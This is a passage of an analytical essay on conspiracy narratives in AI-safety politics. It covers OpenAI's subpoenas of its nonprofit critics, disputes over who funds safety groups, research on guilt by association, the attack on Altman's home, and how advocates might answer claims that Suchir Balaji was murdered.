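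Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because its financial interest is obvious and a few executives could keep a cynical plan secret. As with Sundance's complaint, the text of each proposal matters more than the motive behind it. A rule that made every developer buy expensive tests would protect large companies, while one that applied only above a high threshold of spending or computing power would burden them. Sacks has a good argument when he criticizes a particular approval scheme for its likely cost to small developers. But he is also a venture capitalist, so his interest in light regulation warrants the same caution as Anthropic's interest in stricter rules.

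### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that its critics were working for one of its competitors. Musk had sued to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) said he had quit years earlier because its other founders refused to give him control. Over the following months, its lawyers subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. Two others were Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had worked on California's SB 53, and the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston.

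Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said subpoenas are routine and carry no accusation. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

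OpenAI was in a lawsuit against Musk and had good reason to ask whether he was paying for a campaign against it, but it asked Encode for much more than that. Kwon published the nine requests, and the blogger thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. One was for records of any donation from Musk. Others were for the name of every donor, with amounts and dates, and for all documents and communications about SB 53. Kwon answered that "all" is standard wording, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down.

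The groups denied the connection. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that Musk did not fund it and that they had never spoken to him. Johnston said he would have told OpenAI the same if it had asked, and that his group's tax form showed income of less than $75,000 in a year. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he told Field. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk months before the subpoena.

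OpenAI had little evidence to counter these denials, as Fortune (2025) noted. One clue was that the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), another critic of the restructuring, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned it explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had called the chair a "prop" to hide somebody's identity. Tucker Carlson used the same kind of reasoning from a stray fact when he treated a takeaway order as a sign that Suchir Balaji had been murdered, though officials found that his death was a suicide.

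Michael Page, a lawyer and former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, made the strongest reply to Kwon. Page wrote that because OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it, the company was entitled to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. But Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and three of the other groups had filed no brief. The groups shared an opposition to the restructuring, and all of them had also criticised Musk in public.

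The court was sceptical too. In August 2025 a magistrate judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was pursuing. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported at the end of the month that the judge had, for the time being, blocked further inquiries into the $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it. The ruling concerned the offer, not whether OpenAI had meant to intimidate the nonprofits.

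Calvin believes that the purpose was intimidation and the lawsuit was a pretext, but this is also an inference. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI hired aggressive lawyers and did not supervise them closely. Kwon made that harder to believe when he defended the requests instead of blaming the lawyers. But not all of the company's staff supported the tactic. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

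The subpoenas did harm, whatever the motive. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that answering or fighting them would be expensive and that requests on this scale from such a powerful company would have a chilling effect. Some of the requested documents would have identified former OpenAI employees who had spoken to the Midas Project in confidence. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

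Encode objected to handing over private messages, and Calvin says that OpenAI never replied. By October, Kwon was writing that the time for gathering evidence had ended and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) describes a complaint to California's political ethics regulator in which OpenAI also accused CANI of breaking the state's lobbying rules and hiding ties to Musk. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the regulator ruled on the complaint.

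Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, DW reported. The ruling did not settle who funded the nonprofits. On its website, OpenAI still accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Mark Zuckerberg, but does not name any of the nonprofits there. It has published no evidence that Musk was secretly directing them, and the claim remains unfounded.

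### Secrets and disclosure

The stories differ a good deal in how many people would have to keep quiet, and in what could count against them:

| Story | Who would have to keep the secret | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans First is a front for censorship | A few people at CAIS and in the group | Planning papers about testing and children that show no interest in political speech |
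| EA manufactured the fear of AI | Many researchers, who would have to hide their real opinions | Similar warnings from experts with no EA funding |
| Anthropic spreads fear to rig the rules | A few executives | Support for rules that cost Anthropic more than its rivals |
| Extinction warnings are a smokescreen for large AI firms | Executives at rival companies and the heads of many nonprofits | Campaigns by the same advocates for laws that would hurt those firms |
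| Musk secretly directs OpenAI's critics | Musk's staff and the leaders of at least seven nonprofits | Full donor lists and no contact with Musk's staff |

The Dossier's theory is almost impossible to test, because if "safety" is always a code word for censorship, every safety proposal counts as evidence of the plot, even one about children's chatbots. The stories also contradict each other. The Future of Life Institute cannot easily be a tool of left-wing donors, a smokescreen for the AI companies and a secret instrument of Musk at the same time.

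One complaint about money is nevertheless fair. When one funder supports many organisations, their agreement can look like the independent judgement of many people. Coefficient Giving, for example, has funded CAIS and is also the main funder of Transformer, the publication that investigated Humans First. Transformer disclosed this in the article and still reported the unpaid loan and the unanswered questions, but a sceptical conservative could reasonably want the same facts from a publication with a different funder.

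Some of the totals in circulation are less useful. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, calculated that the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years, and the Washington Examiner repeated the figure in a passage about the AI debate. The total includes grants to nonprofits and left-of-centre political causes, so it doesn't measure spending on AI advocacy. The group also found that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections, which shows that it was trying to win Republican votes, as most lobbying campaigns in Washington do.

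The advocates' opponents face similar accusations. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described midterm election spending by Meta, Google, OpenAI's investors and Anthropic. One researcher told the station that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurism's *Open Secrets* accused OpenAI, which had demanded its critics' donor lists, of using a child-safety coalition as a front group.

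Humans First could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size and terms of its loan, the names of its other large funders, and whether CAIS has any say in its decisions. That would settle whether the group is independent of CAIS, though not what its leaders privately want. Safety groups in general could disclose which of their main donors hold shares in AI companies, since the smokescreen theory depends on those holdings. Groups that campaign against regulation should disclose the same information.

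None of this requires anyone to hand over private messages. As Page pointed out, US law gives no general right to know who funds one's critics, and people who give a watchdog information about a company may need protection from that company. Publishing large donors and loans would not expose these sources. It would have helped people like Renee Spaziani, a local organiser of the Kenilworth protest. On the day of the protest, she learned from a journalist that the chair of the group co-hosting it had helped organise the January 6 rally.

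## Does association with these stories cost safety advocates credibility?

AI safety advocates who want to reach conservatives often appear on shows, sign letters or share audiences with people who tell conspiracy narratives about AI companies. Opponents already accuse some advocates of running front groups, and a friendly conversation with a host who spreads unfounded claims could give those opponents stronger grounds for criticism. Any damage to an advocate's credibility depends on what the advocate did and whose trust they need.

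### Four kinds of association

An advocate who repeats an unfounded claim is responsible for it. If an advocate tells Tucker Carlson that Suchir Balaji was murdered, they contradict the police and the medical examiner, who found that Balaji died by suicide, and may help to accuse living people of a crime. Opponents can then use the recording to tie the advocate to the story.

Leaving a claim uncorrected on air is a lesser fault and easier to commit. A host might say in passing that Balaji was murdered, and the guest, who came to talk about superintelligence, might just answer the next question. Some viewers will take the silence as agreement, and others as politeness.

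An advocate who signs a document alongside someone who makes such claims endorses only the text. Steve Bannon and the Future of Life Institute both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration without adopting each other's opinions. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, presents the political mix as a strength. He says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing".

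An advocate can also gain support from people who believe the stories. Advocates have very little control over this, since they can't ask every mailing list subscriber what they believe about Balaji or the globalists.

Psychologists have tested what happens to people who repeat conspiracy theories, but there is less evidence on other forms of association. Opponents have attacked the signing of joint documents, as The Dossier did with the declaration, but such attacks do not show that anybody thought less of the signatories. The best evidence on unwanted supporters is a single case, the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. There is almost no evidence on the effects of staying silent.

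### How people judge those who share conspiracy theories

Three experiments by Green, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues (2023), in *Making an impression*, asked people to judge an invented politician. The first two used 248 Americans and 250 Britons, and the last used 417 Americans. Everybody read an extract from a campaign speech. In one version the politician said that a hidden group of bureaucrats and intelligence staff, the "deep state", controls national policy. In the other the politician said there was no evidence for this. Participants then rated the politician on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the last experiment:

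| Rating | Politician refuted the theory | Politician shared the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.70 | 3.07 |
| Competent | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Predictable | 3.91 | 3.16 |
| Political outsider | 3.15 | 4.39 |
| Likely to change things | 3.40 | 3.49 |
| Participant's own support | 3.52 | 2.92 |

Sharing the theory made the politician seem less trustworthy and less competent, but much more of an outsider. The fall in support is less certain than it appears in the table, because the psychologists analysed the data twice before they finished collecting them. After they corrected for this, the difference in support narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the differences in trust, competence, predictability and outsider status remained significant.

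The averages also combine very different reactions from participants. Among people with weak conspiracy beliefs, sharing the theory lowered support for the politician by about 1.6 points. Among people with strong conspiracy beliefs, sharing it made no clear difference to support, and the politician who shared the theory was rated about 0.7 points more honest than the one who refuted it. In both American experiments, participants with strongly right-wing attitudes supported the two politicians about equally. The British experiment found no such pattern, perhaps because conspiracy theories were less prominent in British politics.

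If these results carry over to advocates, someone who repeats the murder claim on a populist show would lose little credibility with its audience, but more with a Senate aide or a science reporter who later saw the clip. But the participants were ordinary people recruited online, and they knew nothing about the politician except one short statement. An aide who has worked with an advocate for years knows far more about the person they are judging.

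Experts may have more to lose than politicians, because they gain little from being seen as outsiders. *Impressions of science and healthcare professionals who share anti-science conspiracy theories* (Green, Toribio-Flórez and Douglas, 2023) found that people also formed worse impressions of scientists and health workers who shared such theories than of those who refuted them. Many safety advocates are researchers, and they ask lawmakers to trust their technical judgement.

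Neither set of experiments measured the effect of staying silent. Green and colleagues compared a politician who shared a theory with one who rejected it, but did not include one who heard it and said nothing. Part of the gap between the two may therefore be a reward for rejecting the theory rather than a penalty for sharing it. A silent guest would probably fall somewhere between them, but the results don't show where.

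### Does a movement's reputation rub off?

Psychologists call it stigma by association when disapproval of one person spreads to others who are seen with them. People who study protest similarly ask whether a radical faction damages the moderates in the same movement or makes them look reasonable by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an invented animal rights group that held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that the group blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a different, moderate group. The second experiment did the same with climate groups, and the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies'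 property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

Radical tactics reduced support for the radicals but slightly increased it for the moderates. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 69.3 points when the other group was peaceful and 73.2 when it used radical tactics. Willingness to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Participants seem to have seen the moderates' tactics as milder by comparison, and then identified more with the moderates. Party affiliation made no difference in either experiment. A radical aim, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, had no detectable effect on support for the moderates.

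In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found similar but less consistent results. They showed fake newspaper articles about protests to 485 people in the United Kingdom and 455 in the United States. In the British experiment, about a university's catering, a radical faction raised support for the moderates. In the American experiment, about fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals.

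These results are mildly reassuring for advocates who worry about guilt by association, but the conditions were favourable. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made them easy to contrast, and nobody told participants that the groups were allied. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or turn into harm, if opponents can convince the public that the two groups are one. Opponents of AI safety try to do this when they call everyone from policy researchers to firebombers "doomers".

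None of these studies tested AI safety advocates, and the situations they tested are only loosely comparable. The radicals in the experiments differed from the moderates in their actions and goals, whereas a host who says that OpenAI killed a critic is making a claim about facts. The host also usually isn't a member of the advocate's movement. Still, the contrast effect suggests that a guest could look more reasonable by visibly disagreeing with the host, but not by laughing along.

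### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly gone next and tried to start another fire. According to the federal complaint, he carried a document in which he said he planned to kill Altman and wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". No court had yet tested these allegations.

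Two days later Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported that others replied that AI executives have often predicted disaster themselves. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

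Some commentators went further and called the suspect an activist for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. His link to the group was slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a message of his from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That sounds ominous after the attack, but many people who write such things go on to act lawfully, for example by calling a senator.

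The suspect had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at the companies' offices. The group said he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after somebody told him it would. KRDO reported that, in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

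PauseAI condemned the attack, banned the suspect from its server and published the number of his messages. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun to delete those messages, as the group routinely does when it bans somebody, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them. If a hostile reporter had discovered this first, it could easily have become a story about a cover-up. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published on the day of the attack, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible".

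Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that people had "smeared" her group with a connection to the attack. She had earlier expelled the two founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. Elmore's expulsion of the founders shows people who follow these groups that PauseAI enforced its rules, but a casual reader sees two groups with similar names and a shared history.

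Krishnan's remark was about rhetoric, so it does not depend on whether the suspect belonged to any organisation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction can radicalise young and anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, but one case cannot prove or refute it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risk, took a sensible middle position. He told reporters that the safety community did not deserve the blame, but that it must work actively to prevent radicalisation because its arguments have such high stakes.

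Polls show no sign of a large effect on public opinion about AI. In June 2025, 50 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In June 2026, ten weeks after the attack, the figure was 52 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In March 2026, before the attack, an NBC News poll found that 46 per cent of voters viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent positively, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters two months after the attack and found that 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation.

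But none of these pollsters asked whether people trusted safety groups. A voter can want an off switch for powerful AI and still think that PauseAI is full of dangerous fanatics. To measure any damage, a pollster would have needed to ask about the groups by name in March and again in May.

The attack is also only an analogy for association with conspiracy narratives, because the issue was violence. Nearly everybody in politics condemns firebombing, so PauseAI could do so without losing allies, but a guest who rejects the murder story on Carlson's programme contradicts the host and many of the viewers. PauseAI also didn't choose its connection with the suspect, who joined an open forum, whereas a guest accepts an invitation. Critics could still argue the same way against a guest, by using a broad label to make a real but slight connection seem closer.

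### An argument about allies

Safety advocates disagree about whether to seek a mass following. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would expose serious organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Most people outside the field don't know its arguments well, so they will judge it by whatever is most visible. He points to the damage that Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud did to AI safety, even though the fraud was a much smaller media story than a protest movement could become.

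Leicht also warns about astroturfing. He thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws partly because senators believed that the opposition on the right was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organising that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the phone calls by tracing them back to a few donors. Even support that would have existed anyway would then look bought. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, which is unlikely if the same funders pay for both.

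He was right to expect the accusation, as the row over Humans First, which began with a loan from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has since shown. But avoiding populists does not prevent it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days Elon Musk, replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, called the affair a "psy op" whose groundwork had been laid long before. Thayer suspected a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. His evidence, according to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), was that accounts linked to safety funders had shared Coxon's posts within minutes, that two of those funders had invested in Anthropic, and that a radical AI bill appeared at about the same time. People who agree with a post tend to share it quickly, and none of this shows that anybody planned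 the resignation. The claim is unfounded, but it reached a large audience without Bannon's help.

Secrecy also damages advocates' credibility. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that years of closed-door work by a small circle of experts left the public suspicious of them. When a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, one of their main complaints was that the field was too insular. The researcher Richard Ngo said that outsiders struggle to trust people's stated motives when those motives keep leading to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Advocates who speak only to officials and donors are therefore easy to cast in a story about a globalist plot.

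The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has tried to persuade conservatives by appealing to their own concerns. The same month Leicht published his warning, Miller gave a speech on superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people, including many of the administration's staff. He thinks that most people in AI safety lean left and neglect potential allies on the right. After briefly explaining extinction risk, he spent most of his speech on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. The audience asked good questions, and conservative media showed interest.

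Much of this is ordinary persuasion. A worry about mass unemployment is no less true when a speaker describes husbands who can no longer support a family. But Miller also called the AI industry "aggressively globalist" and urged his listeners to treat the builders of superintelligence as traitors to the nation. He may well have meant only that the companies care little for borders, but listeners who believe in a globalist plot will hear it as confirmation. He could have made the same point in a way that can be checked by saying that the companies answer to no one Americans elect.

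Others want a broad coalition that includes the left. Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI and that whoever turns up with organised voters will shape the result. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, is sceptical of such coalitions because he expects passionate people who misunderstand the issue to overwhelm well-informed advocates. His example, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, is the water that data centres use. An advocate could therefore leave unfounded claims uncorrected at a progressive rally as well as on *War Room*.

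An organisation may quickly decide that an association is too damaging to keep. CAIS hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down. CAIS was responding to its own spokesman's words, which are much harder to disown than a fellow signatory's.

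Leicht advises building narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as artists or parents, and he praises Encode's work with young people. Such organisations would limit the damage from any one embarrassment, but they would not help much in influencing a president whose supporters listen to Bannon. Leicht himself credits Bannon's campaign, far more than PauseAI's, with defeating the moratorium.

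### What the letter to Trump gained

The most visible result of the alliance with populists is the May 2026 Humans First letter to Donald Trump. More than 60 of his allies signed it, including Bannon and the conservative activist Brendan Steinhauser. They compared advanced AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and asked for mandatory testing of dangerous models as well as government approval. In the passages that Axios quoted, the signatories attack "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public but don't allege murder or a secret plan, so a safety advocate could have signed those passages in good conscience.

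The demand went well beyond what the administration wanted. The prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race with light regulation, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval. The letter therefore showed Trump that people he could not dismiss as liberals disagreed with him. It came only a month after the attack on Altman's home, which evidently had not frightened these signatories away from the cause.

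The letter's effect is harder to judge. Most Republicans already agreed with its main demand. In the AI Policy Institute's survey the following month, 72 per cent of them supported mandatory safety tests before release. The alliance may have made that opinion more noticeable in Washington. The figure also suggests that advocates can find plenty of conservative support outside the programmes that spread the murder claim.

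Lost credibility is harder to document. An aide who decides not to return an advocate's call seldom explains why, and a reporter who picks a different expert doesn't announce it. Association with someone like Bannon is also only one possible reason for a cold reception. Another is that many people find predictions of extinction hard to believe. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI.

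Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by recording one interview with an AI safety advocate in four versions. In one, the host never mentions Balaji. In the others, the host says he was murdered, and the guest agrees, ignores the remark or corrects it. Viewers would then rate the guest's honesty and competence, and say whether they would support the guest's proposals. The version in which the guest ignores the remark would cover a case that Green and colleagues left out. A sample of congressional staff would be more useful than a much larger sample of the public.

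Until someone tests whether association with these stories damages advocates' credibility, the case for signing a carefully worded letter is good. The text limits what a signatory has endorsed, anyone can read it, and the gain is at least visible. Advocates can protect themselves further by publishing their own reasons for signing and by withdrawing if a later draft adds an unfounded claim. Interviews are riskier because no one agrees on the wording in advance.

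### Three ways to handle an invitation

An advocate whom Carlson or Bannon invites can decline, appear and correct any unfounded claims, or appear and let them pass.

Declining is right for someone who does not know the record well enough to answer, or who learns from the producer that the murder story is the real subject. But the audience will then hear about AI from people with fewer scruples. Declining also protects the advocate less than it seems to, as Coxon's experience shows.

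Appearing and correcting the story is the best choice for a guest who has prepared. The correction separates the guest from the host, which research on radical factions suggests moderates need. It may also persuade some listeners, because it comes from a critic of OpenAI with no reason to protect the company, though it will annoy others. In the last experiment by Green and colleagues, people with strong conspiracy beliefs thought the politician who refuted the theory was less honest than the other, but they supported the two about equally. A guest therefore need not assume that one disagreement will lose the whole audience.

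Letting a host's conspiracy claim pass in silence keeps the conversation pleasant but has almost no other benefit. If a host says "murdered" and a safety researcher nods, opponents could use the clip for years. Listeners would also think that someone who knows the industry found the claim credible. A guest can reasonably let a remark go when it is one of ten in a long monologue, or when correcting it would derail an answer about something urgent. In that case, the guest should publish a correction the same day.

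### If the host asks about Balaji

A guest on one of these programmes should expect a direct question about whether somebody murdered Balaji. This answer takes about a minute:

> The police and the medical examiner found that Balaji died by suicide, and I haven't seen evidence that anyone killed him. His apartment's only door was deadbolted, and police say the cameras and key records show nobody else going in. His parents don't accept that finding. The city treated them badly and was slow to explain itself, so I'd like the remaining records released. If they showed a visitor nobody could account for, I'd reconsider. I also haven't seen anything that connects OpenAI or Sam Altman with his death. Balaji said the company broke copyright law, which the courts haven't settled. The contracts OpenAI used to have departing employees sign are evidence of how it treated people who might criticise it.

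The official finding comes first because a host may interrupt after one sentence. The guest then gives the strongest evidence for it, because many listeners don't trust the authorities. Naming a fact that would change the guest's mind shows that the guest is weighing evidence, and invites the host to do the same. The answer avoids the phrase "conspiracy theory", which would insult listeners and, judging by the research on labels, probably wouldn't persuade them.

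The guest should also avoid discussing the method or what Balaji might have been feeling, because nobody on the programme knows and speculation about a suicide can harm vulnerable listeners. If the host stays on the subject, the guest can mention the 988 helpline. The guest should not say that Balaji died for the cause of AI safety, because his public complaint was about copyright and the claim would use his death to promote the cause.

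If a determined host follows up by bringing up the supposedly cut camera wires, the guest can point back to the entry log and the deadbolt. If the host says that Balaji's mother blames Altman, the guest can express sympathy for her and repeat that no published evidence connects him with the death, which officials found to be a suicide. The host may also ask why an opponent of OpenAI is defending it. The guest can reply that a false accusation of murder is wrong whoever the target is, and that it would make the true complaints easier to dismiss.

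Many interviews are edited, and the correction is an obvious thing to cut. The guest should tell the producer beforehand that they will record the interview, then record it and post the full answer if the broadcast leaves out the correction.
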